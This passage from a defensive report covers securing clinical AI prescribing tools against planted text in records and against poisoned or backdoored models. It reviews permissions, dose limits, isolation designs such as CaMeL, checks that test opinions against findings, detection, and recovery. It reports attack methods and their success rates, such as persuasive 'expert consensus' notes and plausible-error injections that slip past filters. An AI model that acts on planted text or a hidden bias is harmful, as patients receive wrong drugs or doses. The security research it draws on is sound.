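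Medicine can't fully meet that standard, because a referral letter is supposed to influence treatment. If nothing written outside the hospital could affect which antibiotic the woman with pneumonia gets, her doctor would have to ignore the letter reporting her penicillin allergy. Hospitals can still limit the possible harm by restricting what the tool may do, but every restriction makes it less useful.

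### Separate accounts and narrow permissions

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. An AI tool that works through a doctor's login has all of the doctor's permissions, including permission to prescribe, and the record system logs its actions as the doctor's. If the tool has its own account, the hospital can give it fewer permissions, see what it did, and disable that account without locking out the doctor.

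Many outside programs connect to health records through SMART on FHIR, a standard that expresses permissions as short codes. *SMART App Launch*, published by HL7, the organisation that maintains the standard, uses a letter for each action: c for create, r for read, u for update, d for delete and s for search. A tool with the permission `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` can read and search a patient's prescriptions but can't create one. The record system will therefore reject a new prescription even if a planted sentence has led the model to request it.

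HL7's earlier *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* offered only "read" and "write" permissions, so a tool that needed to add entries could also change existing ones. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* now requires record systems that follow it to support separate permissions for each type of data, and narrower permissions within some types. HL7 notes that a record system can also filter or refuse a request according to the rights of the person who authorised the tool.

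A hospital still has to choose narrow permissions for each tool, and it can't do this for tools its IT department doesn't know about. In the Imprivata survey that found widespread use of unapproved tools, only 17% of executives thought existing ways of managing identities would work for AI without changes (Gliadkovskaya, 2026, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*).

An AI tool that cannot prescribe can still affect treatment if it can change the records doctors use when prescribing. A careful hospital would therefore restrict changes to recorded allergies, weights and laboratory results almost as tightly as changes to prescriptions.

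Narrow permissions don't prevent bad advice, since a tool that can only read the record can still recommend the wrong drug. Their main drawback is inconvenience, because a read-only tool can't prepare orders and the doctor has to enter each one by hand. The hospital could also stop the tool from reading outside letters and portal messages, which would remove a common route for planted text, but the tool would then miss any accurate information in them.

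### Proposals and signed orders

If a hospital wants a tool to prepare orders, it can restrict the tool to creating proposals. HL7's *Medication request intent* defines a proposal as a suggestion that gives nobody authority to act. An order gives that authority, but a plan, which expresses an intention to treat, does not.

These labels, like the draft and active statuses, protect patients only if the record system enforces them. The program that creates a request fills in its intent and status, so an agent under an attacker's influence could label its own request an active order. The letter c in the agent's permissions doesn't prevent this, because it covers creating any medication request. The record system needs another rule, such as limiting the agent's account to proposals and requiring a clinician's account to turn them into orders.

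Another approach keeps the AI tool out of the ordering process. Under a standard called CDS Hooks, the record system contacts outside software at certain moments, such as when a doctor opens a chart. The software replies with what HL7 calls cards, which contain recommendations or suggestions for the doctor. The software doesn't need permission to write to the record. Optum's *CDS Hooks Implementation Guide* explains that clicking the button on a suggestion card fills in the suggested change on the clinician's screen. The doctor then signs the order as usual.

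Separating proposals from orders prevents the software from treating a patient without a clinician's signature, but a clinician can still sign a bad proposal, as clinicians did in a third to a half of comparable cases in the experiments described earlier. A button for accepting the proposal may even make this more likely, because it makes accepting the easy choice. The hospital also loses much of the benefit of automation. For example, an agent that handles refill requests overnight is of little use if every refill has to wait for a doctor to arrive in the morning.

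### Formularies and dose limits outside the model

A formulary is a fixed list of drugs a system may prescribe. In the simulated hospital described in the previous section, attackers succeeded most often at making agents order needlessly expensive drugs. A hospital could prevent many such orders by leaving those drugs off the agent's formulary, as Utah leaves controlled drugs off Doctronic's.

A dose limit works similarly. After the model proposes an order, ordinary code compares the dose with a maximum and blocks anything above it. The code has to run outside the model, because the model reads its standing instructions and the planted letter alike as text. Even if the instructions say never to exceed 750 mg, the model may follow the letter instead.

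Record systems already have suitable places for these checks. In HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, software looks for dangerous combinations when a clinician selects a drug and again before the clinician signs the order. HL7's *Order Sign* describes how the software receives the dose, quantity and route at this second check, while the order is still a draft. An independent program could apply a dose limit at that point, whether a person or an agent had written the order.

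Suppose the hospital limits levofloxacin to 750 mg a day. That would stop a tenfold overdose for the woman with pneumonia, but it would still allow 750 mg every 24 hours even if her kidneys are so weak that she should have it only every 48. To catch that error, the code needs a second rule based on her kidney function. Neither rule would catch a missing antibiotic or a sponsor's drug at an ordinary dose.

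Strict limits can also harm patients who need an exception. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of a near-total block on combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the alerts, versus 13.5% in the comparison group. But the trial ended early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

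A block interferes less with care when it applies only to an AI system. If the agent can't order an unusually high dose, a doctor who decides that the patient needs it can still enter it by hand. The hospital can therefore set much tighter limits for the agent than it could reasonably set for its doctors. An attacker could still get the dose ordered, but only if the agent's false advice persuades a doctor to enter it.

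### A second approval for dangerous drugs

A hospital could require a second clinician to approve any order that an AI system drafted for drugs such as opioids, insulin and blood thinners. An attacker would then have to mislead two people. This helps most if the second clinician works out the treatment from the patient's record before seeing the draft.

Hospitals already use double checks when nurses give drugs, but the evidence on them is not encouraging. *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) covers 5,140 doses that researchers watched nurses give at a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 got one in which the second nurse worked independently. In most cases, the first nurse had already told the second what to expect. Where the rules required double checks, the researchers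 found no clear link between double-checking and fewer errors. Approving an order is a different task, but a pharmacist who starts from an AI draft is in much the same position as the second nurse.

Frequent requests for approval also make people careless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests sorting an agent's actions into three groups by risk. The agent would do low-risk reading by itself, ask for a quick confirmation before some changes, and need stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the organisation. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and did not test the scheme.

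The longer the list of dangerous drugs, the more staff time second reviews take. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 orders a day and a proper second review takes three minutes. If the list covers 5% of orders, the reviews take two and a half hours of staff time a day. If it covers half, they take 25 hours, and the reviewers will probably start approving orders without reading them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

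The measures described so far limit what an agent can do after planted text has influenced it. Some designs also limit which parts of the agent the text can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six of these designs, and an attacker can still change something in each.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | Which action it picks, if the attacker is the user |
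| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | The details of a planned action, such as a dose |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | The information that the second model extracts |
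| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Whatever an earlier step took from those words |

Suppose the doctor asks an agent to start a suitable antibiotic. In the plan-then-execute design, the model plans in advance to read the woman's allergies, kidney results and letters, and then to create one antibiotic order. A planted sentence can't make the agent order an opioid or message her, because neither step is in the plan, but it can still affect which antibiotic the agent orders.

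A tighter version would have a model without tools read the letters and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as whether the letters mention a penicillin allergy. The planning model would receive only the form. The attacker could still get a false answer into a field, but couldn't pass an argument for a particular drug to the planning model. However, if a letter contained something important that the form had no field for, that information wouldn't reach the planning model.

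Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to a medical chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a database or a doctor. They conclude that the summary can't contain an injected instruction if the model has to record the symptoms in fixed fields without free text. The patient can still lie about the symptoms. In another of their examples, a chatbot answers questions about medicines by displaying passages from the official leaflet. It can't make up a false statement about a drug, but a hostile user might get it to leave out a warning.

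Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed the code-then-execute design much further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads outside text but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against fixed rules before every action. For example, a rule could block an order if the drug's name came from another clinic's letter. This resembles Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, because the system no longer treats a stranger's request as if it had the user's authority.

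### What isolation costs

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo. A revised version of the CaMeL paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. Later tests, including those by Xu, Liu and Nakayama in *CapLite* (2026) and those in *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), have found that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but completes far fewer tasks.

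| Test | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Ordinary tasks CaMeL completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open models | 20 of 13,935 | 24.9% | 59.4% without protection |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw's own design |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, four commercial models | not compared here | 4 to 6 of 21 | 13 to 17 of 21 with CaMeL's rules off |

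The low completion rates seem to have two main causes. Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested were small, and 68% of one model's runs ended without a working program. The commercial models wrote usable programs, but CaMeL's rules then blocked many legitimate actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that turning on the rules halves CaMeL's usefulness on banking tasks.

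CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a typical task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without protection. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent.

Newer designs reduce some of these drawbacks. The system that Garby and colleagues built was about as useful on banking tasks as CaMeL with its rules off, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports two sets of fixed rules that each cut attack success below 1%, though with some loss of usefulness. A looser defence can sometimes be the better choice. On a set of newly written attacks, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL cut the attack success rate from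 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of tasks.

None of the AgentDojo tasks is clinical. The loss of usefulness would probably be greater in a hospital, because the right treatment depends heavily on the patient's record. CapLite, the design that Xu and colleagues propose, lets an agent change something only if the user's request states every value that determines whom or what the change affects. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against it, and it used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent. But if a hospital applied that rule to prescribing, a doctor couldn't just ask for a suitable antibiotic. She would have to name the drug and the dose, or confirm them when prompted, and her approval would again be the main safeguard.

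Agents that use software the way a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking, are harder to isolate because they normally decide each step from what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones. An attacker could not add a new step, but could use a false image or button to send the agent down the wrong branch. In a hospital, a plan might order amoxicillin unless the record lists a penicillin allergy. Anyone who can delete the allergy from the record can then make the agent order amoxicillin without writing an instruction.

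### Answers that stay within the task

Isolation protects an AI system's actions better than its answers. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues say that planted text can still change the final answer in their own design. This weakness matters most for tools that only give advice, because the answer is all they produce.

Attackers may also find it easier to get a slightly wrong answer than an absurd one. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary injected instructions, which often ask a model to abandon its task, with instructions to complete the task but make an error. In one example, the attacker asks for a workshop announcement that is correct except for the starting time. When attackers had three attempts per task against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, at least one ordinary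 attack succeeded on 3.2% of tasks, while at least one request for a plausible error succeeded on 36.7%.

The tasks were not medical, but a changed dose or dosing interval is the same kind of error. A hospital that tests a tool only against obvious attacks might therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

### Two healthcare architectures

Two papers apply some of these measures in healthcare. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in real use at a healthcare technology company but gives no attack success rates. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) measures attacks on a program that writes medical reports, though the patients were invented.

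Maiti's paper, from March, proposes four layers of protection.

- A sealed environment keeps an agent that runs harmful commands from reaching other systems.
- A separate program holds the passwords and access keys, so the agent can use a service without seeing its key.
- Network rules let each agent contact only approved addresses.
- Labels and instructions tell the model which text to trust. Maiti calls this the weakest layer, because it depends on the model to obey.

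The abstract says that the company developed and deployed this architecture, but a later section calls the full version a "migration target". By March 9, the nine agents were running on virtual machines with firewalls, network logs and web address filtering, and all had instructions about untrusted text. The company had not yet moved them to the sealed environments or added the separate key-holding program and the lists of approved addresses. The paper describes 90 days of improvements, although the three versions it gives dates for span only five weeks.

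An audit on March 11 found four serious problems, including an agent's settings file that contained 12 access keys. Six of the nine machines had no significant problems, and the company fixed all four serious ones the same day. The repairs were useful, but they don't show how the agents would respond to an attack. Maiti argues, without testing it, that his defences directly address nine of 11 case studies from earlier research. The auditor was also an AI agent with access to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target.

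The approved destinations suggest that these agents did software development, operations and security work. The architecture mostly protects passwords and patient data, and would do little to stop an agent with permission to prescribe from choosing the wrong drug.

Kearns ran his tests in May and June with five small commercial models, which wrote 800 reports and faced 500 attacks. In the original program, one agent had every tool, and a user could alter the data used in its prompts. In the redesign, the server assembled the prompts, and four agents shared the work, each with only the data and tools it needed. A fixed list of permitted tools blocked all others, and a screening program looked for known kinds of injected text.

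Attacks through retrieved X-ray records succeeded 31% of the time against the original program and 10% of the time against the redesign. For attacks through text fields in the patient's record, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. The results varied greatly depending on the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Success against original | Success against redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through the patient's record | 76.7% | 73.3% |
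| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved X-ray record | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Obtain private data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make an agent misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40.0% | 0% |

The tool attacks are the clearest evidence for limiting permissions. The redesign stopped seven attacks that had worked before. In six of them, the planted text still misled the model into trying to use the forbidden tool, but the permission list blocked it.

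The attacks on the diagnosis needed no extra permission, because stating a diagnosis was part of the agent's job. They made up 32 of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign. Two planted notes written as a physician's instructions worked on all five models under both designs. A doctor reading the resulting report would see nothing unusual about its format.

A separate image-analysis program already estimates the probability of COVID-19 from the X-ray. To protect the diagnosis, Kearns suggests having ordinary code copy that number into the report after the language model has finished, so that planted text couldn't change it. The code could then flag any sentence that disagrees with the number. He did not test this.

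The redesign did not make the program less useful. The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler task. The median report took 5 to 72 seconds longer. Costs ranged from 6% lower to 20% higher, except for one model's COVID-19 reports, which cost 51% more. However, the original program was unusually insecure, so a better-designed system would probably gain less security from the same changes. Kearns also wrote the attacks and scored the results himself. He ran each attack once per model and design, and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results.

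### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any hospital. They show how the measures combine.

Suppose an AI tool at one hospital recommends drug doses in 10,000 consultations. Planted text reaches the model in 100 of them and changes 30 recommendations. Clinicians accept 15 of the changed recommendations, and a dose limit blocks 12 of the resulting orders, leaving three wrong orders. At another hospital, an attacker has altered the model itself, and it gives wrong recommendations in 500 of 10,000 consultations. Clinicians accept 250 of these, and the dose limit blocks 200 of the resulting orders, leaving 50 wrong orders.

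| | Planted text | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recommendations changed | 30 | 500 |
| Accepted by clinicians | 15 | 250 |
| Blocked by the dose limit | 12 | 200 |
| Wrong orders that remain | 3 | 50 |

Clinicians accept half of the wrong recommendations in both hospitals, and the limit blocks 80% of the resulting orders. The calculation is the same:

wrong orders = recommendations changed × share accepted × share that passes the limit

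That gives 30 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3 for the planted text and 500 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 50 for the compromised model. The second number is larger only because the compromised model was involved in every consultation, while the planted text reached one in a hundred.

Keeping outside text away from decisions could reduce the 30 changed recommendations, but it would do little about the 500, because the model that makes the decisions is itself compromised. The second hospital depends on its clinicians and its dose limit. If better review cut acceptance from 50% to 25%, wrong orders would fall from 50 to 25.

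The 80% figure may be optimistic for a deliberate attack. An attacker who knows the limit can choose doses just below it, or change the drug instead of the dose.

The limit can also fail completely if it relies on data that the attacker has falsified. Suppose the 15 accepted orders in the first hospital are all for levofloxacin every 24 hours, and that the patients, like the woman with pneumonia, should get it every 48 because their kidneys are weak. The limit calculates kidney function from the creatinine result in each patient's record. If the attacker has falsified that result for all 15 patients, as in the earlier example of the woman, the limit blocks nothing, and 15 wrong orders remain instead of three. In the second hospital, 250 would remain instead of 50.

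A fixed maximum of 750 mg a day doesn't depend on the creatinine result, so an attacker can't weaken it by falsifying that result. However, it would never catch this error. To do so, a limit would have to use a kidney function result from a source the attacker can't change.

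## Checking recommendations, detecting tampering and recovering

Permissions and dose limits can't stop a wrong recommendation that stays within them. A hospital can still check recommendations before doctors see them, watch for signs that someone has changed the tool, and trace the affected patients afterwards. One recent check cuts the success rate of planted text to between 4% and 7% on exam questions, if the recorded facts about the patient are true. Noticing that something has gone wrong is harder, and accidental faults in much simpler software have lasted for years.

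### Testing opinions against findings

Sakib and colleagues found that after following a planted opinion, a model would usually reject it when asked to judge it separately. Their defence, published in October 2026, makes this separate check routine. It relies on a distinction doctors already make in their notes between findings (what the patient reports and what staff observe or measure) and judgments (diagnoses, recommendations and instructions).

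Suppose someone has planted an opinion in favour of amoxicillin in a letter about the woman with pneumonia, and the system recommends amoxicillin despite her penicillin allergy.

1. A small model labels each sentence in her record as a finding or a judgment. Her allergy and blood results are findings, and the letter's opinion is a judgment. A sentence that contains both counts as a judgment.
2. A larger model looks for any judgment that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If there is none, the answer stands. Here, the letter supports amoxicillin, so the check continues.
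3. The larger model tests each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's answer, and its instructions tell it to disregard who supposedly made the judgment. The opinion in favour of amoxicillin fails because of the allergy.
4. Software removes the judgments that failed, and the system answers again from what remains.

When the researchers skipped the separation in the first step, the planted text could be used as evidence for its own claims, and a note citing expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

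On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 22–61%, depending on the system, to 4–7%. Accuracy without an attack fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. The defence was less effective on MPIB's planted documents, where it cut harmful answers from 27–34% to 12–20%.

Most failures happen in the third step. In records where the system had followed the planted text, the first step labelled that text correctly 97% of the time, the second passed 96% of those records on, and the third rejected the text in 87% of the records it received. Multiplying these rates shows that the defence catches about 81% of the attacks that would otherwise work.

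### Why filters miss a clinical opinion

Sakib and colleagues compared their defence with seven others. The table gives the average success rate of their eight kinds of planted passage against a single Qwen model and against MDAgents, a team of models running on Llama.

| Defence | How it works | Single Qwen model | MDAgents on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.7% | 60.9% |
| Warning | Tells the model that the record may try to change its instructions | 20.1% | 61.1% |
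| Repetition | Repeats the task after the record | 23.6% | 55.5% |
| Delimiters | Marks where the record starts and ends | 30.3% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Flags suspicious records, which then get no answer | 18.3% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | Also flags records | 18.7% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | Uses a model to find and delete planted text | 14.3% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Replaces Llama with a version trained to ignore instructions in the record | not applicable | 54.7% |
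| Check against findings | Removes unsupported judgments | 4.1% | 7.4% |

The filters are good at catching orders to the model. On MDAgents with Llama, PromptArmor cut the success rate of both kinds of order from above 97% to 2.3%. But it cut the rate for the expert-consensus note only from 53.4% to 43.5%. Such a note looks like thousands of genuine ones and contains no unusual instructions. It is dangerous only because its medical content is wrong for the patient, which the filters weren't designed to check. PromptArmor flagged none of the misleading texts in MedMisBench or MPIB.

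Training a model to resist attacks has the same weakness. Meta-SecAlign learned to ignore instructions in untrusted text, but a passage can persuade by stating an opinion, without giving an instruction. In the single-model tests, five of the six persuasive passages succeeded more often against Meta-SecAlign than against ordinary Llama. Meta-SecAlign was also less accurate than Llama without an attack, at 76.5% compared with 83.2%.

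A hospital could make a filter stricter, but attacks are probably rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains planted text, and a strict filter catches 90% of planted documents but also flags 1% of legitimate ones. Staff would have to review about 110 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### What the check costs

The check also removes some correct opinions from a record. To measure this, Sakib and colleagues added true notes that supported the correct answer. With MDAgents on Qwen, a true note raised accuracy on the licensing exam from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% when the defence was on. On the hardest part of MedMisBench, true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence on.

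The check keeps an opinion only if the model can confirm it, so most of the benefit of specialist advice is lost in difficult cases, where that advice is most needed. A hospital could reduce this loss by exempting notes from its own specialists, but an attacker with a specialist's login could then bypass the check.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. In a test of 100 cases, attackers who knew how the defence worked but had only one attempt succeeded 3% to 14% of the time. An attacker who didn't know about the defence, but could rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the system's answers, succeeded 27% to 35% of the time, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. Limiting repeated attempts would therefore be a useful addition, especially for a chatbot that patients can use freely.

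The extra steps use about 8,000 tokens per exam case, which costs only about $2 for 1,000 cases. However, the first step makes a separate request for every sentence, so longer records cost more. If an exam case has about ten sentences, checking a hospital record with 5,000 would cost around a dollar, although the hospital could save the labels and reuse them. Exam cases also contain few judgments, so the defence had little to check when nobody had planted anything, and it intervened in only about 1% of those cases. It would probably intervene much more often in real records, which contain many judgments.

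### When the findings are false

The check assumes the findings are correct. If an attacker has changed the woman's recorded creatinine from 1.8 to 0.8, the first step will label the false value as a finding, and the third will use it as evidence.

The check could even make matters worse. Suppose a kidney specialist has written that the patient should have levofloxacin only every 48 hours, and the system follows this advice. The advice no longer fits the recorded creatinine, so the check might remove it, and the system might then recommend the drug every 24 hours. Sakib and colleagues say that hospitals have to verify findings at their source, for example by comparing the recorded result with the laboratory's copy.

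The defence also can't restore a deleted allergy entry, and it offers little protection against an altered model. If the model favours a sponsor's drug and no judgment in the record supports that choice, the second step has nothing to check and the answer stands.

### Faults that lasted for years

Without a working check, a hospital depends on someone noticing that the advice has changed. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an investigation of four accidental faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alerts followed fixed rules, so their correct behaviour was much easier to define than a language model's.

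| What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code for the heart drug amiodarone changed, but the alert still looked for the old one | 9,774 missing reminders to test thyroid function | November 2009 to February 2013 | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Someone added two conditions to a rule, apparently by mistake | 176,708 missing reminders to test two-year-olds for lead | 850 days | On a graph, after the fault had ended |
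| A software upgrade changed how alerts worked | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users reported it immediately |
| An outside service stopped recognising drugs such as aspirin | 69,592 extra alerts to prescribe them | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

Staff quickly noticed the extra alerts, some of which suggested mammograms for a two-month-old boy, but they did not notice that other alerts were missing. An attacker who makes a tool leave out a warning or a treatment would benefit from the same failure to notice omissions.

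The amiodarone fault also took effect gradually. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered reminders, and new patients weren't due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. The total number of reminders therefore fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A backdoor that affects only a few patients would be similarly hard to see in the totals.

The investigation of the lead reminders shows why a hospital needs reliable records of changes. Staff were supposed to log every edit by hand, but there was no entry for this one. A software fault had made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the edits from the automatic log, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had changed.

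Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital executives responsible for clinical software, 27 of whom had experienced at least one such fault. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users, but only nine from routine testing. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, but Wright, Ai and colleagues later found similar patterns across different organisations and record systems (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018).

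### Noticing that a tool has changed

A supplier can digitally sign each release of a model, so that the hospital's software refuses to run a file that anyone has altered since it was signed. This would stop a technician or intruder from editing the model's weights unnoticed. The signature should also cover the standing instructions, which are easier to change. But a valid signature only proves that the supplier approved the release. If someone poisoned the training data, or the supplier is dishonest, the harmful model will still carry one. A hospital that uses a model on the supplier's servers never receives the file, so it can't check the signature itself.

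For each recommendation, the hospital can also record the model version, the standing instructions, and where every piece of the input came from. If staff later find a planted sentence in a letter, they can look up every recommendation that used it. The record shows which account entered a statement, but not whether the statement is true. The hospital must also prevent attackers from editing the record, or they could remove the evidence.

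Wright and colleagues recommend retesting existing rules after every change, and having someone other than the editor do it. For an AI tool, a hospital could go further and run a fixed set of invented cases every day, because the supplier may change the model without telling anyone. If the test cases are a random sample of real questions, the chance of catching a change is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of questions affected)^(number of test cases)

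The compromised model in the previous section's example gave wrong recommendations in 5% of consultations. Sixty test cases would reveal it about 95% of the time. If an attacker changed the answer to only one question in 1,000, the same 60 cases would reveal it only about 6% of the time. If the change didn't affect any of those cases, repeating them every day wouldn't reveal it. With 60 new cases a day, the chance of detecting it would rise to about 83% after a month.

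This calculation assumes that the testers can recognise every wrong answer, which is difficult when a model words its answers differently each time. It also doesn't apply to a backdoor with a rare trigger, because testers would almost certainly never type the trigger.

The hospital can also monitor what doctors prescribe. After finding the amiodarone fault by chance, Wright and colleagues plotted daily counts for all 201 active alerts, and the gap in the lead reminders stood out at once. For prescriptions, a simple alarm goes off when a drug's share rises more than three standard deviations above normal:

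alarm level = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here, p is the drug's normal share and n is the number of patients. Suppose 30% of pneumonia patients normally get levofloxacin. A hospital with 100 such patients a month would get an alarm only if the share rose above about 44%, while a group of hospitals with 10,000 patients would get one at about 31.4%. Only organisations that can combine data from many hospitals can therefore detect small changes. The supplier is often one of them, and it may be responsible for the change.

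Real prescribing also varies with the seasons, drug shortages and new guidelines, so some alarms would be false. These alarms also detect only changes. If a tool favours a sponsor's drug from its first day, prescribing may shift when the hospital introduces the tool, but staff will expect some shift then and may not suspect anything.

Slow detection greatly increases the harm. In the earlier example, the compromised model left 50 wrong orders for every 10,000 consultations. If the hospital had 10,000 consultations a month and took a month to notice, it would have 50 wrong orders to find. If it took 850 days to notice, as with the lead reminders, it would have about 1,400.

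### Recovering from the QRISK2 error

A fault in British general practice shows what recovery involves. The QRISK2 formula estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Doctors use it to help decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into its record system, SystmOne. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the calculator lacked some clinical codes, and TPP made errors translating others into SystmOne's codes. As a result, the score could be wrong when the calculator filled in a patient's history from the record.

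The errors went back to 2009. In *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to GPs, Geddes says that TPP identified them in April 2016. But GP leaders told the magazine Pulse that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP withdrew the tool. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, was investigating by 12 May, according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016). On 9 June, the MHRA (2016) announced that TPP had fixed the problem.

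TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. The regulator described the number as limited and the overall risk as low, which is compatible with TPP's figures because most of the errors were small. A wrong score mattered mainly if it moved a patient across the treatment threshold, and TPP expected only a "handful" of those patients to need another appointment.

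**Switching off.** TPP disabled the calculator while it investigated. Doctors could instead use the online version of QRISK2, which didn't have the fault. A hospital that relies on an AI tool needs a similar alternative, or staff will be reluctant to switch the tool off when they only suspect a problem.

**Restoring a sound version.** Going back to the previous month's software would not have fixed the fault, which was up to seven years old. TPP had to create new code translations and have the calculator validated again. If a hospital's model has been poisoned, every version it has kept might also be affected. If planted text caused the problem, staff have to remove it before restoring the tool, or the tool will read it again. They also have to correct any notes the tool has written, because these stay in the record after the model is replaced.

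**Finding the patients.** TPP ran the corrected calculator on its records and produced lists of patients for each practice. The first warning covered only scores since October 2015, so a list based on it would have missed more than six years of patients. Some patients had since moved to practices that used other software, so a national data agency traced them and sent their old and new scores to their current doctors.

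**Reviewing treatment.** NHS England told practices to start with patients who weren't taking a statin but had either a new score of 20% or more or a condition that called for a statin regardless of the score. Three of the four priority groups were people who might have missed out on treatment. A review of existing prescriptions alone would not have identified any of them as lacking a drug, and a hospital recovering from an attack would face the same problem.

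The new scores used current data, so they couldn't show exactly what a patient's score should have been years earlier. If a patient already on a statin had a new score below 10%, nobody could tell whether the patient had never needed the drug or the drug had lowered the score.

Recovery would probably be harder with a language model. QRISK2 always gives the same result for the same data, so TPP could recalculate every score. A language model may answer differently the second time, and the patient's record will have changed. Unless the hospital kept the original input and output, it may never know which patients got bad advice.

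### What the FDA requires

In the United States, a supplier's duties depend largely on whether its software counts as a medical device. Congress added cybersecurity requirements for connected devices in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). The requirements, in section 524B of the main law on drugs and devices, took effect in March 2023. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, lists the main duties as monitoring for security flaws, having a process for disclosing them, releasing patches promptly, and supplying a list of each device's software components.

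The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, gives nonbinding recommendations for how manufacturers should meet these legally binding requirements.

Separate rules cover reports of harm. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. These rules apply only once someone suspects the device is at fault, so a model that slightly favours one acceptable drug over another would probably never be reported.

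Much clinical decision support isn't a device at all. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, software falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
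- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not rely mainly on the software.

Under the guidance, the FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the guidance's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA might therefore not enforce the device rules, including those on cybersecurity and reporting, for a tool that advises the doctor of the woman with pneumonia.

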